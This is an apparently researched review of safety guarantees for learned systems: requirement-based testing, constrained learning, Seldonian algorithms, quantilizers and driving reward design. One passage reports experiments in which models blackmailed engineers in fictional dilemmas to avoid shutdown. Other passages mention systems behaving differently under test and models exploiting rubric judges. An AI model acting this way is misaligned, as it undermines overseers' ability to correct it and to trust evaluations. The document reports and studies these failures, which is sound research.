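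The 5 percent is the chance that a bad system passes. The chance that a system which passed is bad also depends on how many bad systems developers submit. The certificate does not count violations within the margin, so if a requirement allows a car to hit 1 percent of obstacles, a car that hits 10 percent does not count as violating it.

Good systems can easily fail this test. Suppose each requirement allows a failure rate of 10 percent, and a system passes if it fails at most three of 35 examples. A system that fails 5 percent of the time will fail about one requirement in ten, and has practically no chance of passing all 600. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 78 percent chance of passing them all. Language models have the same trouble with long checklists. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the strongest model it tested met every criterion on only 40.4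 percent of tasks. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95 percent of the time, independently, meets them all only 36 percent of the time.

After a failed test, engineers will fix the fault and try again. If they submit 20 flawed versions, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64 percent. They need new requirements for every attempt, because they have tuned the system on the old ones. Raising the number of requirements to 1,199 per attempt keeps the risk of passing any flawed version below 5 percent over 20 attempts.

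### Requirements about rare disasters

A margin of 0.1 is too large to be useful for fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so a useful margin would be around 10⁻⁸ per mile. With that margin, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ examples for each of the 600 requirements. If an example is one mile, each requirement would need more than 1,000 years of all the driving in the United States.

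This number is so large mostly because the formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for any loss between 0 and 1, including a coin toss, whose average varies a lot from sample to sample. The loss for a fatal crash is almost always 0, so its average varies far less. If the requirement allows no failures in the sample, the calculation behind RAND's 275 million miles applies. A car with a failure rate of γ per mile has an even chance of failing at least once in about ln 2 / γ miles, so the number of examples needed grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

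| Failure rate to catch | Examples per requirement, general formula | Examples per requirement, no failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,466 | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34.7 million | 6,932 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 69 million |

A requirement that allows some crashes needs a bound that takes the low rate into account, such as the Chernoff inequality. For a limit τ and margin γ, this inequality gives a sample size of 2 ln 2 × (τ + γ) / γ². If τ and γ are both one crash per 100 million miles, about 277 million miles of testing give at least an even chance of detecting a car with more than twice the permitted rate. The same difference between 1/ε and 1/ε² appears elsewhere in learning theory. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), for example, the amount of data needed is proportional to about 1/ε if some rule in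 the family is exactly right, and to 1/ε² if none has to be.

Even with the better bound, testing 600 requirements at 69 million miles each takes about 42 billion miles. To have a 90 percent chance of driving that far without a failure, a car would need a failure rate of about one in 400 billion miles, or about 1/4,000 of the limit.

Testers can use fewer examples by choosing different situations, which Aligned-PAC allows because each requirement has its own set of examples. Suppose a child runs into the road once in a million miles and a car kills one such child in 100, or one child per 100 million miles. If testers stage the same event with a dummy and require 69 runs without a fatal hit, they have an even chance of catching a car that does worse than this. That is a million times fewer examples than before. But testers have to think of this situation, and to turn the result into a rate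 per mile they have to know how often children run out and assume that dummies behave like children.

### Training to meet a list of requirements

Training under limits is older than Aligned-PAC. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) keeps one main objective and adds a fixed list of constraints, each with its own loss, data and limit. A family of rules is learnable under constraints if, with enough data, a learner can find a rule that probably comes within ε of the best permitted rule on the main objective and exceeds no limit on an average loss by more than ε. Other limits apply to each case separately, and the learned rule may break these on at most a fraction ε of cases.

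Any family of rules that is learnable without constraints is provably also learnable with them. The amount of data needed from each source grows as it does without constraints, with (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where d measures the family's complexity. Given enough data, the estimated losses are accurate for every rule in the family at once, so a rule that meets the limits on the sample will nearly meet them in reality. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) builds on the same definition for limits that have to hold at every point.

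Finding such a rule is a separate problem, and for neural networks it is hard. Developers often add a fixed penalty for breaking each limit, but this does not guarantee that the result is within the limits. Chamon and Ribeiro instead raise the penalty on a limit while the network is breaking it. Their guarantee for this method assumes that the losses are convex, that the network is flexible enough to come close to every rule in a broad family, and that some setting of the network meets all the limits by some margin. Any shortfall in flexibility worsens performance on the main objective but does not loosen the limits. In one experiment, a small network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Without constraints, reversing a person's recorded gender changed its prediction in about 8 percent of test cases. With a constraint on each case, its predictions were insensitive to gender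 in over 99 percent of the test set.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua drop the main objective and use a similar method, called proxy-boosting, to meet a list of n requirements:

1. Give every requirement the same weight and train a policy on the weighted average of the losses.
2. Test the policy on a fresh example from each requirement.
3. Increase the weight of requirements where the loss was above the limit, reduce the weight of the others, and train again.
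4. After B rounds, keep all B policies and pick one at random each time the system is used.

If two requirements start with equal weight and a policy misses one limit by 0.2 and meets the other with 0.2 to spare, an update with a learning rate of 1 raises the weight of the missed requirement to about 60 percent and lowers the other to about 40 percent.

The proof assumes that some single policy meets practically every requirement in the pool with slack γ, and that training comes within ξ of the best possible result for every weighting, where ξ is smaller than γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random mixture meets every training requirement if B is at least 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / (γ − ξ)². With 600 requirements, a slack of 0.1 and a training error of 0.05, that is about 120,000 rounds of training. Unlimited test data in every round would reduce the bound to about 5,100 rounds, which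 is still far too many for a large network. Real training may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Choosing a policy at random at the end is awkward for a car. If one policy in 20 runs every red light and the others run none, the mixture runs 5 percent of red lights and meets a limit of 10 percent, but one trip in 20 is extremely dangerous.

### A driving test for values

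A human driving test takes under an hour because examiners assume a lot about people, for example that someone who stops for one pedestrian will stop for the next. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works out what an examiner must assume about a machine for a short test to prove that it is aligned. The paper defines a machine as ε-aligned if its regret under the human's reward is at most ε from every starting situation.

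Their main theorem assumes that the machine is rational, meaning that it always chooses the best actions under some reward of its own, and that this reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same features. The examiner can then ask the machine which of two routes it prefers, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. In one small grid world, the human's reward is 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for crossing land and −50 for entering water. A rational machine is provably aligned in that world if it answers two questions correctly. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other that it prefers crossing land to entering water.

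Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially designed environments are enough to determine whether a rational machine is aligned in every environment with the same situations and reward, even if the available actions and their effects differ. The examiner must be able to build any environment and see the machine's whole policy in it, which is unrealistic for a car. If the examiner can only ask what the machine would do in particular situations, no test can prove exact alignment, because the machine may choose differently next time.

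In a driving simulator, the best tests derived from a simulated human's preferences classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of these tests had only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 percent accurate.

A test of six questions can replace 600 requirements because it assumes the machine is rational, which implies that a machine that answers correctly will also act correctly in situations nobody asked about. A neural network might answer questions about routes one way and drive another way. The pass-all test avoids this assumption by checking behaviour directly, but it still requires the system to behave the same under test as in use, which general-purpose AI models increasingly might not. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) argues that a useful definition of misalignment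 has to separate "strategic" misalignment from other failures, since otherwise all technology counts as unsafe. It proves that most learning algorithms in use at the time were not strategically misaligned. Aligned-PAC does not make this distinction and counts every broken requirement, whatever its cause.

### Whether success carries over

The validation theorems can detect a system that does well only on its training requirements, but they do not show how to train one that does well on the others. Chatbot developers have some experience with this problem, because many train on rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good answer, which an AI judge uses to assign each answer a reward.

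In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. On the same questions, its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the answers' length by 42 percent did not restore their quality, and using a different judge gave the same ranking. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The drop in the physician-criteria score is good evidence for holding some requirements back from training, because a developer watching only the rubric score would have seen steady improvement.

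*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that quality outside the training domain first rose and then fell while the training score kept rising. Leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric criteria at each step improved quality outside that domain, possibly because the model could no longer rely on the same shortcuts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports that training on expert-written rubrics produced substantial gains that transferred to other tasks. *Autorubric* (2026) found a gain on a different instruction-following test after training on about 320 prompts, but the gain was not statistically significant.

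*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a more serious failure, in which models in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on prompts very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer, but did not improve the models' results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles they should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did carry over, although this material looked nothing like the tests. In another experiment, Anthropic trained versions of a model on different statements of values, then gave them identical training data about preferences between cheeses. On unseen questions about subjects such as literature and transport, each version followed the values in its own statement. Models that perform identically on the requirements they were trained on can therefore behave differently elsewhere.

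Training data can fit more than one rule, as the red-light driver's recordings fitted two motives. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photos of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The network might learn a rule that swaps the labels when that pixel is yellow. They prove that a learned rule will carry over to new data if it and the true rule both depend on few features, and the new data resemble the old on all the features that either rule uses. Other features can change completely. In an experiment, they trained a model on data from California and used it to predict incomes in Texas. As the model used more features, its accuracy in California kept rising or levelled off, while its accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8 percent with about 100 features and fell to 77.3 percent with about 700.

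Without an assumption of this kind about the learner, nothing can be guaranteed. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in which a principal trains an agent in some situations and hopes that its preferences also change in others. Training carries over if the principal knows which biases the agent could have and full alignment is among them. The principal then does best to overcorrect the agent in the training situations. If any bias is possible, training in one situation has no value for the others.

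Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner needs, but note that the question is easy for a finite list of candidate policies whose exact losses are known. In that case, the earlier calculation for a million policies also applies to requirements, so 3,501 training requirements are enough to estimate, to within 0.05, the share of the pool that each policy breaks. For neural networks, the known measures of complexity often give bounds too loose to be useful even for ordinary learning.

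One objection is that this treats the problem too much like overfitting. A forum post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, argues that neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules helps competence generalise more than it helps human values generalise, and that the main obstacles to alignment lie elsewhere. If that is right, adding requirements may improve training less than Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hope. The pass-all test would still work, because it does not depend on why a system fails.

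### Who writes the requirements

Every guarantee in Aligned-PAC is relative to the pool of requirements, so the pool has to represent what people want. If a requirement about pedestrians has a one in 2,000 chance of being drawn, 600 random draws will miss it 74 percent of the time. A car that hits every pedestrian could then pass, and the certificate would still be correct, because the car breaks far fewer than 1 percent of the requirements. It seems sensible to test the most serious requirements every time and draw only the rest at random. The number of requirements can also be misleading, since 600 requirements about stop signs on different streets are little better than one.

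The choice of requirements is partly political. Chamon and Ribeiro warn that learning under constraints does not by itself make a system safe or fair, and that the policies that determine the constraints can be important sources of bias.

Tests can also measure a requirement incorrectly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which an AI judge gives an answer a high mark on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. The judge might, for example, credit a medical chatbot with warning about a drug interaction that it never mentioned. If developers use the same judge for training and for scoring the held-out criteria, the chatbot can learn to exploit this fault and then pass the test the same way.

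Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements from a description of what people want. It could propose losses and limits, build the examples, and study how candidate systems fail to find missing requirements. The theorems cover an agent that draws requirements independently from a fixed pool. An agent that adapts to each system's failures would probably find more problems, but the theorems would no longer apply. Developers could use an adaptive agent during training and one that draws from a fixed pool for the final test.

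They also acknowledge that the agent and the system may share blind spots. If both learned about driving from recordings of people, the agent might permit the car to roll through stop signs as often as people do. Every held-out requirement would then allow this, so the car would pass no matter how many the testers drew. Requirements from a different source, such as traffic law or crash investigations, would be more likely to expose the fault.

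## Near-optimal, good enough and no worse than today

A car meets a requirement if it stays within the limit, even if a better car is possible. Theorems about learned rewards mostly bound regret, which is how far a system falls short of the best possible performance. Regulators, hospitals and banks can ask for either kind of guarantee, or for another kind, and their choice affects how much data a proof needs and which harms it rules out.

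### Four standards

In this table, J(π) is the true return of a policy π, and J* is the highest true return that any policy can reach.

| Standard | Condition | What a proof has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | J(π) ≥ J* − ε | The return of π and the best possible return |
| Above a threshold | J(π) ≥ τ, for a number τ that people fix in advance | The return of π |
| No worse than a baseline, with high confidence | J(π) ≥ J(baseline), with probability at least 1 − δ over the data behind the choice of π | The returns of π and the baseline |
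| Best subject to hard limits | Each kind of harm stays within its limit, Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ, and no other policy within the limits has a higher return | The harms of π and the returns of all permitted policies |

The best possible return is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because the best policy may take actions that do not appear in the records. Developers working under hard limits often prove that the policy respects the limits, then search for a high return without proving that they found the highest.

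A "good enough" threshold may be impossible to meet, whereas keeping the current policy always meets the "no worse than today" standard. A near-optimal policy can be worse than current practice. For example, if human drivers fall 0.4 short of the best possible performance and a theorem guarantees only that a car is within 1 of it, the car may be worse than the drivers.

A hard limit can apply to the average harm or to the chance of a large harm. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is too low for 10 minutes every day under one policy, and for 1,000 minutes on one day in 100 under another. Both average 10 minutes a day, but the patient may not survive 1,000 minutes in one day. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a training method that limits the probability that total harm exceeds a threshold, whereas most methods limit the expected harm. Its theory assumes that total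 harm has a smooth distribution. This assumption suits minutes of low blood sugar better than deaths, because a death either happens or doesn't.

### A small regret and a large death toll

Human driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, or one per 20 million five-mile trips. Suppose a robotaxi company makes a million of these trips a day, and the true reward for each trip subtracts 1 for every minute it takes and 10 million for a death, so that a death counts as much as 19 years of travelling.

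| Policy | Minutes per trip | Trips per death | True return | Regret | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best car | 20 | 100 million | −20.1 | 0 | 4 |
| Human drivers | 20 | 20 million | −20.5 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Hasty car | 20 | 1 million | −30.0 | 9.9 | 365 |
| Slow car | 35 | 100 million | −35.1 | 15 | 4 |

The worst possible policy kills someone on every trip, so returns range over about 10 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hasty car therefore has a regret of about one in a million. A theorem that guaranteed a scaled regret below 0.001 would be a strong result in learning theory, but a car that kills someone on one trip in 1,000 could satisfy it. Raising the penalty for a death would not help, because the range of returns would grow with it. To exclude the hasty car, ε must be about one in a million. If the data requirement grows with 1/ε², that takes a million times as much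 data as an ε of 0.001.

The slow car has the largest regret in the table but kills no more people than the best car. Both would meet a limit of one death in 50 million trips, and the hasty car would not, so near-optimality is not necessary for safety either.

Anyone who fully accepts this reward must prefer the hasty car to the slow one. Over a year, the slow car adds 5.5 billion minutes to passengers' journeys, while the hasty car causes 361 extra deaths, which the reward counts as 3.6 billion minutes. The ranking reverses if a death counts as more than about 29 years of travelling, and few people would claim to know the right number. A hard limit lets people decide how many deaths they will accept without agreeing on that number.

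### Seldonian algorithms

A new policy that looks no worse than the old one in the records may just have been lucky. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, describe algorithms with a built-in check against this. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer has to build an algorithm that satisfies

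Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the training data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm produces from it, and g measures how far the solution exceeds what the user will tolerate. The user chooses g and δ, and does not need to know which solutions are harmful. For a medical treatment, the user could score each recorded day −1 if something bad happened and 0 otherwise, and define g as the current treatment's average score minus the new treatment's. The algorithm then works as follows:

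1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. In candidate selection, it uses one part to find a single solution that it predicts will do well on the main objective and pass the safety test.
3. In the safety test, it uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

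Suppose the user wants to limit a harm to 10 percent of cases, with δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm has to add a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the harm rate it observes in n held-out cases. With 100 cases, the margin is 12 percentage points, so even a candidate with no recorded harm fails. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 points, and a candidate passes if its observed rate is at most 6.1 percent. With 10,000 cases, the cut-off rises to 8.8 percent.

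A refusal counts as safe under the constraint, so an algorithm that always refused would satisfy it but be useless. The guarantee also covers only the harms the user wrote down. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address behaviour the user never considered.

Strict guarantees can need a lot of data. In an invented hiring problem, the algorithm had to predict applicants' aptitude without overrating one group relative to another by more than 0.1. A strict Seldonian version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. A version that Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian needed about 10,000. It assumed that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true, but still kept its error rate below the permitted 5 percent.

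They also used the quasi-Seldonian version to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods overrated men relative to women by about 0.27 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept this gap to 0.03 points or less, but their prediction errors were slightly larger overall.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm for reinforcement learning on insulin dosing. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. People with type 1 diabetes often inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which harms them over the long term, and too much makes it low, which can cause confusion, coma and death. The simulated patient's dose came from a standard formula:

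dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR.

A physician has to tune the settings CF and CR for each person. The researchers assumed that a physician had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times and used settings drawn at random from these ranges. For this patient, a CR of about 10 was close to the best, and a CR of 8.5 often led to dangerously low blood sugar.

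The algorithm chose among 27 narrower sets of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. It evaluated each set by averaging over the days when the random settings fell inside it, about 25 in every 100, and corrected the average with an imperfect model of the patient to reduce noise. The objective penalised any departure from the target and counted low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The constraint was that, with probability at least 95 percent, the change must not increase low blood sugar, weighted by severity. With so few candidates, the algorithm could test all 27 without splitting the data, dividing the 5 percent chance of error among the tests.

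The researchers ran the constrained algorithm and the same algorithm without the constraint 200 times each. Without the constraint, the algorithm often proposed doses that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised this. The share of such proposals fell to 5 percent or less only after about 75 days of data. The constrained algorithm never increased low blood sugar. It made its first changes with about one month of data, made changes often from about 75 days, and always found an acceptable change by five months.

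High blood sugar increased because the constraint did not cover it. When the researchers then ran the experiment with a constraint against increasing the time spent with high blood sugar, all 27 candidates either broke this constraint or did worse on the main objective, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. The algorithm also stayed well within the 5 percent limit for all ten adults in the simulator, under each of four constraints.

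This is good evidence that the method can work with a realistic amount of data, at least when the choice is among 27 simple options. The simulator left out physical activity, which strongly affects blood sugar, and Thomas and colleagues warn against using the algorithm on patients as it stands. The guarantee is also relative to the physician's starting ranges, so if those cause frequent low blood sugar, a change that causes it just as often still satisfies the guarantee.

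### The price of caution

Keeping the current policy gives worse results if the new one would have been better. In the insulin experiment, this loss was small, because the constrained algorithm started changing the policy often at about the time the unconstrained one became safe. The loss can be much larger when the user demands more confidence. Under Hoeffding's inequality, reducing δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes 2.3 times as much data.

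Suppose a new treatment would cut complications from 10 to 5 percent, and a hospital needs records of 1,000 patients to approve it at δ = 5 percent. At δ = 0.1 percent, it needs 2,300. The extra 1,300 patients get the old treatment in the meantime, and 65 of them have complications that the new one would have prevented. Now suppose the treatment instead raises complications to 15 percent, and doctors would notice after 10,000 patients and 500 extra complications. The stricter test lowers the chance of approving it by up to 4.9 percentage points, which prevents at most about 25 complications on average. If the treatment is as likely to be good as harmful, the stricter test therefore causes more complications than it prevents. If doctors would notice only after 100,000 patients, the stricter test could prevent about 245 complications, which would justify the delay. The right δ depends on how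 quickly people would notice a mistake and whether they could reverse it.

Caution can also lead people to return to a more dangerous option. If passengers lose patience with the slow car in the earlier example and drive themselves, deaths rise from 4 a year to 18. A car that never leaves the garage meets every limit on collisions, so a collision limit needs to be paired with an objective or a limit on delay.

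### Quantilizers

A Seldonian algorithm needs a measure of the harm. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer for cases where nobody knows what the harm will be, but people have a source of behaviour they trust. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it as choosing a random action from the top n percent of some distribution, ranked by expected score. The distribution might be the actions people take, weighted by frequency.

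If the top share is q, the quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as people do. If D(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and the harm from each action is zero or more, then

expected harm ≤ sum over all actions of (D(a)/q) × harm(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm when people choose).

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what people cause, for any kind of harm, including kinds no one has thought of.

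Suppose a haulage company's drivers use 1,000 routes equally often, and each route saves a different whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,000. The route that saves the most crosses a weak bridge and does $10,000 of damage, which the company's score doesn't count.

| How the program chooses | Chance of using the bridge | Average saving | Average damage | Saving minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the drivers do (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | $501 | $10 | $491 |
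| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | $951 | $100 | $851 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | $996 | $1,000 | −$4 |
| The highest-scoring route | Always | $1,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 |

The damage equals the bound because all of it lies on the highest-scoring route. Choosing from about the top 14 percent would be best here, but nobody could work that out without knowing about the bridge.

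Taylor proved that no other method gives a higher expected score than quantilization for the same bound on harm. A method that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as people do would break the bound if all the harm came from that action. A comment on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* concludes that developers might as well use something like quantilization when they have a policy they know is safe and know nothing about the harm except that it is never negative. Picking the highest-scoring of N drafts, a common way to improve a chatbot's answers, has a similar bound. Each reply becomes at most N times as likely, because it must be among the N drafts to be picked.

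A tenfold increase in harm is too much where the usual level is barely acceptable. A 0.1-quantilizer trained on human driving could raise deaths from one in 20 million trips to one in 2 million. The bound also weakens when the quantilizer makes repeated choices. Suppose nurses give a slightly high dose one hour in ten, independently each time, and high doses score higher. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately each hour gives the high dose every time. Nurses would give six high doses in a row in only one of a million six-hour periods, so the bound over six hours allows a millionfold increase. Choosing from the top 10 percent of six-hour plans restores the tenfold bound, but the developers then need to know how often nurses follow each plan.

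Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out, and that it holds if there is an upper limit on the good the score misses. Without that limit, large benefits can offset large harms in people's average, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the missing harm is limited but the missing good is not, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

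Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and with agents trained to maximise a flawed score, in three simulated tasks. The quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned forward and fell over. The most selective quantilizer did much better than imitation in that task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was the pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, which a trained network only approximates.

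### Capability and catastrophe

The 2026 catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns very capable systems without any such restraint. It covers fixed learned rewards that are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on outcomes. An outcome is everything that follows from a policy, and its true reward is between −1 and 1.

They use the threshold standard, defining a catastrophe as an average result below a safety threshold that lies between two reference points. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. A robot following such a policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The second, the primordial value, is the best average result when a highly capable system maximises a reward that contains no information about what people want. They assume that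 this value is close to zero and much lower than the contemporary value, because a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world in ways people hate.

They prove a lower limit on how much a learned reward must reveal about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold, primordial value + half its standard deviation).

KL is the divergence between two coins whose chances of heads equal the two values. For each outcome, a capable system that tried to bring it about would have some chance of succeeding, averaged over the worlds it might face. The factor p is the highest of these chances. If each outcome is possible in only one world in a million, the reward has to specify a good outcome for about a million different cases. With a threshold of 0.5, a second value of 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the limit is about 4 million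 bits. One comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so people would have to make at least about 4 million comparisons.

A large company could collect that many comparisons, but Marklund and colleagues' numbers are far larger. They estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The limit is that large only if good outcomes are astronomically rare among all the outcomes a system might aim for. This is plausible for a system that could reshape the world, but less so for one that only steers a car.

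The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is terrible doesn't help predict whether similar ones are. This is a very strong assumption, because people can condemn a vast number of outcomes at once by objecting to a car killing pedestrians. A second theorem lets known groups of outcomes share a reward, but treats the groups as independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the limit stays enormous if outcomes in the same group are possible in the same worlds, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Both theorems also assume that what people want is independent of what is possible, and that the system knows its world and maximises its reward perfectly. Today's systems usually stop learning before release and may not maximise anything afterwards.

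Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for problems with finitely many policies and outcomes. They limit the system's capability by penalising it for departing from the best uninformed policies. However little information people provide, some learned reward and some weak level of optimisation together beat the contemporary value on average, so the outcome is above the safety threshold and better than doing without the system. The law requires that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others.

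This result shows that limited capability can be both safe and valuable, but not how to achieve it. The proof uses a reward made of a weak signal of the true reward plus unrelated random noise. Real learned rewards can be wrong in systematic ways, such as favouring rolling through stop signs, and the theorem does not guarantee a gain for those. It also does not specify how much to optimise or how large the gain would be, and the gain could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capability reduces the value a system can produce, and suggest letting people keep correcting the reward while the system is in use. Their argument for limits is about very capable systems, and a weak system with a poor reward could still cause plenty of ordinary harm.

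### When closeness to the best matters

Many uses of AI do not need near-optimal policies, but in some a policy that falls well short of the best is harmful.

A treatment with severe side effects may do only slightly more good than harm. Suppose a cancer drug saves 12 patients in 100 when doctors choose the doses as well as possible, and its side effects kill 10. A dosing program that saves 80 percent as many patients with the same side effects saves 9.6 and kills 10, so patients would do better without the drug. The program has to save about 83 percent as many patients as the best dosing to break even.

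In an emergency, there may be no safe default. A Seldonian algorithm can keep the current insulin settings when it is unsure, but a car skidding towards a crowd has to do something, and run-time safety rules designed to keep it out of such situations may no longer help. If braking would kill someone 30 percent of the time and swerving 5 percent of the time, the regret from braking is 25 avoidable deaths per 100 such emergencies. Doctors treating a stroke face a similar problem, because waiting for more evidence also harms the patient.

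A poor baseline makes the baseline standard too easy to meet. If 40 percent of patients die under current care and 10 percent would die under the best possible care, a program proven to be no worse than current care could leave 30 avoidable deaths in every 100 patients. Non-inferiority trials in medicine have the same weakness if the comparison treatment does not work well. Setting the threshold by the best care available anywhere would help, since a hospital can estimate that without knowing the best care possible.

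Finally, some people have a duty to seek the best terms for someone else. A broker who sells a client's shares at an acceptable price has not done the job if a better price was readily available, and best-execution rules reflect this. The broker's price should be compared with the prices the broker could have found at the time. These are far fewer than all possible policies, and people can often check them from market records.

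## Autonomous driving

Driving is the field where people can best compare proofs with results. Engineers have published a provable rule for avoiding rear-end collisions, and Waymo has published crash figures for more than 270 million driverless miles. Neither depends on the driving policy's training objective, which engineers usually build in stages.

### How engineers build driving objectives

In many new systems, a single network turns sensor data and navigation commands directly into a planned path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, explains that the network first learns to imitate recorded human driving. The training score measures how far each planned path lies from the one the human took, so a smooth path and one that brakes hard for no reason can score the same. Small errors also build up once the car drifts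 into situations that the recordings barely contain.

Engineers then refine the policy with other signals. Rule-based rewards score a simulated drive on measures such as collisions, progress and smoothness. They are easy to compute and reproduce, but Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss subtler qualities, such as whether a car gave way at a natural moment. Learned reward models are meant to capture these qualities. DriveCritic, for example, learned to score driving from people's choices between pairs of examples. Other methods adjust the policy directly from such pairs, without a separate reward. One of them, TakeAD, uses pairs from moments when a human driver had to take over.

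A reward that adds all these qualities together has to set an exchange rate between progress and safety. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, try to avoid this by paying for progress only once a path is safe. Their reward is

reward = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P.

F is 1 if the path causes no collision, stays on the road and leaves enough time to react to other vehicles, and 0 otherwise. S measures safety margins and P measures progress, each from 0 to 1. An unsafe path scores at most 1 and a safe path at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for breaking any of the three conditions.

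Sun and colleagues also taught the model to correct its own failed plans. On a benchmark of four-second plans, the two steps together raised the overall score from 87.7 to 91.7 out of 100. Most of the gain came from higher scores for staying on the road and making progress. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.6 to 98.7.

The strict ranking applies to single paths, but training maximises the average reward over many. A car that never moves and has perfect safety margins earns 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 each time. A car that makes full progress with perfect margins earns 2.75 when it is safe. Even if its unsafe plans earn nothing, its average is higher if at least 2.5 / 2.75 = 91 percent of its plans are safe. A car that breaks a safety condition in almost 9 percent of its four-second plans can therefore earn a higher average reward than a parked one. Starting from a competent policy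 probably keeps training far from this outcome, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

### Rewards that favour a crash over a parked car

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same comparison with a parked car to test published rewards. It introduces eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which it studies in detail. A reward that fails any of the first five checks in this table is flawed, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

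| Problem to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Paying for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 papers did this |
| Ranking two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | A racing car hugged the centre of the track, which slowed it down |
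| Missing outcomes | All 10 rewards lacked at least one, such as passenger experience |
| Counting one outcome twice | No count, but a penalty for collisions and another for repairs would overlap |
| Tuning the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers left out part of the problem |

Rewarding a particular way of driving can backfire. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The most lopsided weights are in a reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. According to Knox and colleagues, it gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that is wrecked halfway through a one-kilometre trip would get about 501 points, while a parked car would get none.

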